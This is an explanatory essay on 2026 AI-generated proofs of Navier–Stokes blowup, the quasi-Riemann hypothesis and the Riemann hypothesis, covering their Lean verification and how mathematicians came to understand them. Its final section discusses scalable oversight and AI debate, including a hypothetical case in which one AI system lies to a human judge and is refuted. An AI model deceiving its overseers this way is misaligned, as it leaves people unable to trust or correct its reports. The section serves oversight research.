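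### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water. With the viscosity set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of moving fluid. The term Δu represents viscosity, which evens out differences in speed, and the second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress.

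Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling the question. Its official statement allows a proof either that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (versions A and B) or that some flow, possibly under a smooth outside force, breaks down (versions C and D).

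OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on a bounded part of it. The total energy stays finite, but the highest speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem covers every positive viscosity and leaves statements A and B open.

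OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones and to some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents soon settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, so OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at 6 to 10 million dollars at OpenAI's public prices.

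### How the proof works

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University rewrote the argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a shrinking vortex, and *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) corrects it where it fails to satisfy the equations.

Let λ be the square root of the time left before the breakdown. Halfway along the vortex, its core has a width proportional to λ. Its length is proportional to λ^(1−δ) and its speed to λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a fixed number below 1/200. The energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

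λ² × λ^(1−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ).

When λ falls to a hundredth, the fluid moves slightly more than a hundred times as fast, but the core's energy falls to about a hundredth. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite. OpenAI compares the stretching vortex to spaghetti, but the core has to become more than 10²⁰⁰ times thinner before its ratio of length to width grows tenfold.

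This vortex satisfies the equations only with an added force f. Any smooth incompressible flow satisfies them if we may choose f, because we can define it as the difference between the two sides. Here that difference grows as fast as the acceleration, so the force would become infinite too, and the theorem would be worthless. The proof has to remove almost all of the difference.

It does so with small, rapid waves in a ring-shaped region around the core. Suppose a wave moves the fluid outward with speed a cos s and around the axis with speed b cos s, where s changes quickly from place to place. Each speed averages to zero, but their product, ab cos² s, averages to ab/2. The wave therefore carries spin outward without carrying any fluid outward on average. Where this transport varies from place to place, it acts on the average flow like a force, and the right waves can cancel the difference.

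The choice of waves is limited, because the vortex determines how they behave. Its shear first strengthens a wave, and viscosity then damps it. Each kind of wave also carries momentum in a fixed direction. If a wave becomes twice as strong, it carries four times as much, but no change of strength reverses the direction. Two kinds of wave with strengths a and b together carry

a²P + b²Q,

where P and Q are their fixed directions, so they can only produce directions that lie between P and Q. The vortex must be shaped so that the difference always points into this wedge, which is why its construction is so complicated. Part I is about 180 pages long.

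The first waves leave smaller errors, which may point in any direction. Lei and Ren keep those waves and add weak ones of the same shape. If a main wave of strength a becomes a + e, its transport is proportional to

(a + e)² = a² + 2ae + e².

The middle term can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of e, so it can correct an error in any direction. The last term is much smaller and goes into the next round. After infinitely many rounds, the remaining difference falls to zero faster than any power of λ, and so do all its rates of change. The difference is therefore smooth even at the moment of breakdown, so it can serve as the force f.

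This outline is short enough for a person to grasp, and it explains why the breakdown happens. It isn't a proof, because a proof must also control every error that the waves create, and those estimates take up most of the two papers.

### From an unreadable paper to a readable one

In September even specialists lacked such an outline. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page manuscript was "not written for humans" because it didn't show which parts were important and which were routine. Neither doubted the result. The Lean code had compiled, and Gómez-Serrano said there was a consensus that the proof was correct.

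The rush to publish made the work harder to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with AI tools, and a dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement had forced him to publish his own preliminary results, which he also considered not very well written.

Specialists made progress within the month. Lei and Ren published a paper in September and another in November. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduced a simpler model of the vortex's core that makes its construction clearer and removed some intermediate steps from the correction rounds. Together the two papers are about 280 pages long, over a hundred pages longer than OpenAI's manuscript. A readable proof can be longer than an unreadable one because explaining why each part is there takes space.

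Scientific American reported that the Clay problem as written was solved, but that many experts think of it as a problem without an outside force, and that it was unclear whether the proof could work without one. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved that flows sharing certain properties with OpenAI's vortex stay smooth if the force is analytic in space, which means that a power series describes it near every point. A force of zero is analytic, so these flows can't break down without an outside force. To prove this, they had to know which features of OpenAI's construction mattered, and the Lean check doesn't provide that information.

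By late October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong had reportedly said that specialists had largely understood the ideas, which were new but not too hard for people to understand. Lei and Ren's survey of related work is consistent with this. Mathematicians had long studied short waves on moving fluids, and Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had used rapid oscillations to produce a chosen average stress in the Euler equations. The new idea was to use waves whose behaviour the shrinking vortex determines, and to design the vortex around what those waves can do.

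On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, a result that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that experts had expected their strategy. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The plan is easy to follow, but the approximate solution comes from a numerical calculation, so part of the reason this flow breaks down may be a long list of numbers. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also released a human-readable proof that the Euler equations can break down without a force. AI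 tools contributed heavily to both results, and both have Lean versions.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results from an unreleased model. Some of the papers needed corrections and others were withdrawn, according to Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*. The most important result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

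ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers and study its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0. Apart from the negative even numbers, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that each of these zeros has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that none of them has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's manuscript gives 7/8 as such a number. Because these zeros are symmetric about 1/2, their real parts must then all lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

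The boundary limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. If no zero has a real part above θ, then a simple formula counts the primes up to x with an error of at most about x^θ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For x = 10⁸⁰, θ = 7/8 limits the error to about 10⁷⁰, and θ = 1/2 limits it to about 10⁴⁰. Before October, nobody had proved such a limit for any fixed θ below 1.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published thirteen days after the release, reports that experts had already unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. It needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos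 ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Radziwiłł condensed the 49-page argument to half a page within a few weeks.

The theorem gives some idea of the approach because it also covers zeta's relatives, called L-functions, including a family that belongs to the number system built from √−3. Multiplying zeta by a suitable L-function gives a member of that family. Every zero of zeta is also a zero of the product, so a boundary for the zeros of the whole family also applies to zeta's. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows that the method relies on moments, which are averages of powers of such functions, and that proving the boundary for the whole family at once helps in choosing the moments.

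Cubic Gauss sums, the subject of Dunn and Radziwiłł's best-known joint work, belong naturally to the same number system, so they probably provide one of the connections. For a prime p, such a sum adds cos(2πn³/p) for every n from 0 to p − 1. According to IFLScience's *After 175 Years, Two False Conjectures, And The Birth Of Computing*, Ernst Kummer worked out 45 of these sums by hand and guessed in 1846 how their values are distributed, but he was wrong. Dunn and Radziwiłł completed their proof of a later conjecture about the sums in 2021.

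Only readers who already know most of this theory can rebuild the proof from a half-page plan. Someone new to number theory would need years of study first. OpenAI also released a second proof with a weaker boundary of 11/12. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton relays OpenAI's statement that people had edited this version for readability, and reports that Dunn believed it to be correct.

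| | Can a fluid under a smooth force reach unlimited speed? | Can the zeta function have a zero with real part above 7/8? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | A few lines | One line and the definition of zeta |
| Cost of finding the answer | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Unknown |
| Cost of checking it | Running Lean on the formal proof | Running Lean on the formal proof |
| Shortest explanation known | An outline of about a page, and about 280 pages with every step | Reportedly half a page for a specialist |
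| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Does not arise | Does not arise |

### Logical and intelligible proofs

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede use the Navier–Stokes proof to distinguish two notions that mathematicians usually treat as the same. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on to other experts, connect with what they know and use to make progress. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without first understanding its main ideas, but an AI system can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

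They insist that a solution has to be both. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes had the opposite fault: it offered great insight without complete proofs, and two critics complained in 1993 that such work could block a field instead of inspiring it. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Lean code a genuine and important contribution, but they describe the result as an answer and doubt that it was yet a solution. They compare it with 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. The Clay Institute explained that it wanted a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

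The distinction between an answer and a solution is useful, but whether a proof is intelligible depends on its readers as well as its text. OpenAI's manuscript contained the waves and the wedge of directions from the start, yet specialists needed weeks to work out their purpose. An answer can therefore become a solution without any change to the original proof. This is consistent with De Toffoli and Duede's account, since they write only that the situation was not yet clear.

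### What proof digestion adds

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, describes specialists' work on these proofs as digestion, which means understanding a correct proof, simplifying it and connecting it to other mathematics. His post of 20 November ranks that day's three results by how far they have been digested, which suggests that digestion happens in stages. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is at the earliest stage, with only Lean code. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a paper with a broadly clear strategy, but somebody still has to write it up professionally. The Euler proof is already human-readable. The quasi-Riemann proof seems further along than any of these, since a specialist has condensed it and others have extended it.

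A mathematician who finds a proof has usually tried many approaches that failed and learned why. According to Superinteressante, Tao calls this knowledge a "penumbra". Some of it reaches the published paper, because the author knows which steps matter and writes accordingly. If a page holds roughly a thousand tokens, OpenAI's agents wrote several hundred thousand times as much text as the manuscript contains, so the manuscript can include only a tiny part of what they tried.

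Readers can recover some of the understanding that surrounds a proof. The vortex in OpenAI's proof is complicated because a simpler one may leave a difference that no combination of the available waves can cancel. Lei and Ren explain this at the start of their second paper, before the estimates. A reader who knows this can tell which changes to the vortex would ruin the proof.

### What an unexplained answer is worth

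Some people value an answer even without an explanation. Dallas Albritton, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that "it is a huge deal to know the answer". With the answer, researchers at least know which theorems to stop trying to prove.

How much more it is worth depends on what other people can do with it. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day, and a carefully designed vortex under a carefully designed force won't change weather forecasting. The main practical hope lay in the methods, which Buckmaster described to NPR as a new toolkit for understanding complicated flows. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is different, because many results in number theory depended on it. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already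 follow from the weaker hypothesis.

Several papers used the answer within weeks. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) concerns a number Λ that is zero exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best unconditional upper limit was 0.2, and the paper lowers it to 0.13963 by assuming OpenAI's theorem, without examining the proof or the Lean code. *On the prime geodesic theorem* (2026) deals with loops on curved surfaces, which behave in some ways like primes. In that theorem the error grows like a power of the quantity being counted up to, and OpenAI's boundary would lower the exponent from about 0.6936 to 0.6905. The formula for the exponent needs only the boundary σ:

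1/2 + 1/(7 − 2σ).

The full Riemann hypothesis for L-functions allows σ = 1/2, which gives 2/3. A reader can make that substitution without knowing why either theorem is true.

Other authors had to understand the argument to improve the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* both moved the boundary of the zero-free half-plane, and the second reached 0.8748867 by extending the proof's estimates. The gain over 7/8 is only about 0.0001, and the full hypothesis makes it obsolete. But the estimates, which the theorem alone would not have provided, may be useful for other problems.

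Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that knowledge is of little use if people can't understand it well enough to apply it, so experts who can explain machine results should become more valuable. In an experiment with a German newspaper, he and his colleagues found that readers who had tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones trusted the paper less but visited it more. He expects demand for mathematicians to behave similarly. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* mentions thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs that mathematicians still have to go through, so there is plenty to explain. The argument is weaker if machines learn to explain results too, and De Toffoli and Duede think future systems will probably write proofs that are both formally certified and fully intelligible.

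## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, and the only text for human readers was a four-page note. Five days later colleagues of his published a version about 150 times shorter, and by then other mathematicians had begun to work out the main idea.

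### The hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis puts every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, at a real part of exactly 1/2, and so limits the error in counting primes. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives an example. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and it is wrong by only 38,262. Counting can't show that the formula stays this good for ever. But Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x is always below

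√x × ln x / 8π

once x is above 2,657. For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million.

Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, such as

L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. One form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of all these functions behave like zeta's.

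### A proof without a paper

A timeline in the note, which Alpöge says Claude compiled, dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 and credits Claude with the crucial steps. In a footnote, he warned that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and conceded that it "might make zero sense".

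At least one specialist agreed, telling Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously.

Alpöge wrote that he had left out a paper because it would have been unreadable, and that his own attempt had passed 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he described the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and expected that much of it would prove unnecessary.

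### What the checks covered

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so the first thing to check was the statement of the theorem. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, already defined the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this definition more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody can have adapted it to suit the proof. Formal statements can easily go wrong over details such as the exception for 1. Zeta has no value there, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta has a meaningless one at that point.

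On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, had published on 12 November, eight days before the announcement.

1. The statement must be correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed Mathlib's definition.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
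3. The code must prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's definition into a separate file that used nothing of Alpöge's, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched it.
4. The proof must be valid. Several checkers accepted the raw file.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in one of them. Other people have now written alternatives to Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each step, in other programming languages. Lean (2026), a presentation on the language's website, notes that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

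Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files himself and published a log of his checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds and that nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took about 27 minutes 42 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. He also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any step Alpöge had left unproved would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

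*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still running the whole raw file through Lean's official kernel, along with an end-to-end check. The joint statement had already listed that kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof.

The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks cover five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same to hold. None of these checks could show which of the 17 million lines contain the important steps, or whether those steps are new.

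File size is also a poor measure of how hard the proof is to understand. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* relays an estimate of about 239 million bytes, which makes the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples more than 800,000 times as large. Yet a reader can learn in an afternoon how the triples proof works, because it treats billions of cases in the same way. Alpöge's proof contains many different kinds of mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects distant parts of mathematics. According to Superinteressante, the mathematician Filippo Nuccio said that it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last fifty years.

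### Outrage and admiration

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge's readers had only code, without a paper. Specialists had already complained about the writing in machine-made proofs. Maksym Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis horribly written and said that any journal would reject them at once. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up after two hours on a paper by Claude about a related problem.

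Conrad's complaint about conduct has some force, because an author who can't answer questions leaves other people to explain the proof. But Alpöge had admitted the gaps in his knowledge, and withholding the proof until he had mastered it would have denied others the chance to help.

Other mathematicians were more impressed. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told The Economist that the proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann proof, which had itself astonished him (the article appears in Hindustan Times as *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Before the joint statement, James Maynard was already 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. By early December he was "super excited", but he found it "slightly unsatisfying"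 that the proof had come from AI, and noted that no person yet fully understood it.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge could receive its million-dollar prize. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

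### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Volunteers began trying to shorten the proof almost immediately. A project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. The volunteers used a program to delete everything the main theorem never refers to, even indirectly. This removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

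On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and several colleagues published two much shorter versions of the proof. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* quotes his account of the method, which he said he could not describe in full. He replaced each defined term with its definition until the proof was one long argument with no definitions, looked for simplifications, and then organized the result into definitions again.

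To see why this can work when deletion fails, suppose that one file proves a fact about all whole numbers and another uses it only for even ones. Deletion removes nothing, because the second file refers to the first. Once the two are written out together, it is clear that nothing uses the half of the proof about odd numbers. Sernau added that some parts needed completely new arguments. For example, his team removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old statement about number systems built from roots of 1.

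| Version | Files | All lines | Lines of code only | Reduction, counting all lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's, 20 November | 175,187 | 17.4 million | About 15 million | – |
| Readable, 25 November | 801 | 477,000 | About 300,000 | 36 times |
| Compact, 25 November | 792 | 113,000 | About 76,000 | 154 times |

Counting only code, the compact version is about 200 times shorter than the original. Press reports described a larger cut of 99.6 per cent, a factor of about 229, because they compared all the lines of the original with only the code in the compact version.

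The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The compact version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer if Mathlib is already compiled. Both new versions prove the same five theorems from the same three axioms, and the independent checkers accepted them too. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own check of the compact version on 26 November.

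Most of the original's length therefore came from how Claude had written the proof rather than from what the theorem required. Even the 6.6 per cent that contains the final argument is more than a million lines, about ten times as long as the compact version. The length of any known proof is only an upper limit on the length needed, just as the length of the shortest known program that prints a string is only an upper limit on the string's K.

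The compact version may not be close to the minimum either. A programmer called jychang wrote that he had finished about 70 per cent of his own version, using OpenAI's models, when Sernau's appeared. He had written 35,000 lines, which suggests a total of about 50,000 if the remaining 30 per cent is proportional, but nobody has checked his work. All these counts leave out Mathlib, which every version depends on. Mathlib has about two and a half million lines, though the proof uses only some of them.

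The longer version of the proof is clearer. It has about four times as much code as the compact version, so comments account for only part of its extra length. Claude also wrote a guide to it and many explanations. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the longer version is the better starting point for a reader who wants to follow the reasoning.

Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, while Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and advice. Sernau cautioned that only machines had checked the result. No mathematician had read it through, and no paper accompanied it.

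### Divisibility against size

Stepanov's 1969 proof concerned a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof has to show that a certain set of points is not too large. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a zero at each of these points, repeated at least m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so there are at most D/m points. He took derivatives to show that the zeros were repeated.

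Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge's note describes a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts. These are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another by means of theta functions, which are sums such as

1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …

with square numbers as the exponents. Each lift in the chain does the work of a repetition in Stepanov's polynomial. The chain has to be about as long as the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof is trying to limit, and Alpöge says that Claude found this length.

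Rubinstein has explained the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a nonzero whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million.

A textbook argument that goes back to Pafnuty Chebyshev in the nineteenth century uses the same tension in a much simpler setting. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is

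C(20,10) = 184,756 = 2² × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19.

C(20,10) is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, because those primes divide 20 × 19 × … × 1 and nothing in the denominator cancels them. In the same way, C(2000,1000) is divisible by every prime between 1,000 and 2,000, so it is at least as large as their product. Each of those primes is larger than 1,000, so the product of 201 of them would be larger than 10⁶⁰³. But C(2000,1000) is less than 2²⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁶⁰³. There are therefore at most 200 such primes, and the actual number is 135.

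This method gives only a rough limit. In Rubinstein's account, the divisible objects come from elliptic curves with complex multiplication. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and complex multiplication is an extra symmetry that only some of these curves have. On the curve y² = x³ − x, replacing x with −x and y with y√−1 turns one solution into another. These objects make the conflict between divisibility and size strong enough to give the exponent 1/2 that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

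### How long is the explanation?

Days after the announcement, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that he expected mathematicians, working together, to be able to write up the proof in fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000 (HeadTopics, *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*).

The first attempts came quickly. Rubinstein wrote his second draft, dated 22 November, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It had 265 pages, and a central step still rested on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. By about the end of the month, a project called rh-lean-roadmap had published an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had prepared one of 1,155. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and connect it to the Lean code. AI tools wrote much of both texts, and no independent person had reviewed either in full.

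Naskręcki's version would take nearly four months to read at ten pages a day, which is fast for such material. It is therefore close to the limit of a human-sized explanation, and only for readers who already know much of modern number theory. The 15 steps are well within that limit, but a person who knows only those steps has to trust the checkers for everything between them.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to Dedekind zeta functions, the counterparts of the zeta function in larger number systems, for two important classes of these systems. An independent check the next day found that the new code compiles and relies on three extra axioms, as Axiom Math had disclosed. Each axiom stands for a published theorem that nobody had formalised, and somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. The quick extension suggests that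 the method was usable within nine days of its release, but it does not show how much of the method any person understood.

| | On 20 November 2026 | At the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | One line and the definition of zeta | The same |
| Cost of finding the answer | About six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude | Five more days for the shorter versions |
| Cost of checking it | 21 hours to compile the code, and minutes for a checker to verify the raw file | One or two hours to compile the compact version |
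| Shortest explanation known | None beyond a four-page note that experts could not follow | An outline in 15 steps, and 1,155 unreviewed pages with the details |
| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Does not arise | Does not arise |

### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the generalised hypothesis on his blog. It was by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on it for almost twelve years without AI. The manuscript has about 940 pages and uses a completely different approach.

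Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, spent months examining the manuscript and described it as credible and without major gaps. Masullo was more cautious, saying it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that he released it only because of Alpöge's announcement. Many specialists are waiting to give an opinion because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Members of the Lean community have begun to discuss how to formalise the manuscript.

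If Masullo's proof holds, mathematicians will have two unrelated explanations of the same fact. Unlike the expositions of Claude's proof, his text has an author who can say what each part is for, but no checker has confirmed his proof yet.

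## Putting superhuman arguments before human judges

Mathematicians can wait months for a readable version of a proof, but someone who has to approve an AI system's code or engineering plan may have only an hour and may know less about the subject than the system does. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Most proposals involve giving the supervisor an argument short enough to judge, which is possible only if such an argument exists.

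### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation, much as a universal Turing machine can run any program. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. A review in *Physics Today* describes the book's theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason.

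*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, objects that two computers can both be universal in principle and still differ enormously in practice, because real machines have finite memory and speed. Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar doubt when he interviewed Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that we would never notice if there were something no person could think of, so our record of success can't show that we are universal explainers.

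The objection about time matters most to a judge with a deadline. But Deutsch's claim is compatible with every case so far, because he holds that people can understand any explanation, not that every result has a short one. If some processes are irreducible, as Wolfram believes, a person could understand the rule and the reason for running it but would still have to wait for the outcome.

### Answering a smaller question

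A judge may not need the full explanation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it for flaws. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing the calculation. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a function from a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the program.

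Questions about what would change an answer can also have short replies. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depended on a black pawn on h6, and a club player can understand that without repeating the search.

"Is it safe?" is harder. A single failing input proves that a program is unsafe, but a proof that it is safe has to cover every input, so the claim has the same form as "this machine never halts". The answer is one word long, but its justification may be as long as the proof for Skelet #17, or longer. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI safety researcher Sam Bowman expresses a more ambitious hope, that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood.

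### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The hope is that training on this zero-sum game rewards honesty, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

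One example is counting the primes from 1 to 64, of which there are 18. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

1. Alice claims 11 primes from 1 to 32 and 8 from 33 to 64. Bob disputes the 8, because there are 7.
2. She claims 4 from 33 to 48 and 4 from 49 to 64. Bob disputes the range from 49 to 64, which has 3.
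3. She claims 2 from 49 to 56 and 2 from 57 to 64. Bob disputes the range from 49 to 56, where only 53 is prime.
4. She claims 1 from 49 to 52 and 1 from 53 to 56. Bob disputes the range from 49 to 52.
5. She claims none for 49 and 50, and 1 for 51 and 52. Bob disputes the second pair.
6. She claims that 51 is prime and 52 is not. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and Alice loses.

The judge has done some small additions and one division. For the primes up to a trillion, the same game takes 40 rounds. If Alice's first claim is true, every later claim she needs is also true, so Bob has nothing to attack.

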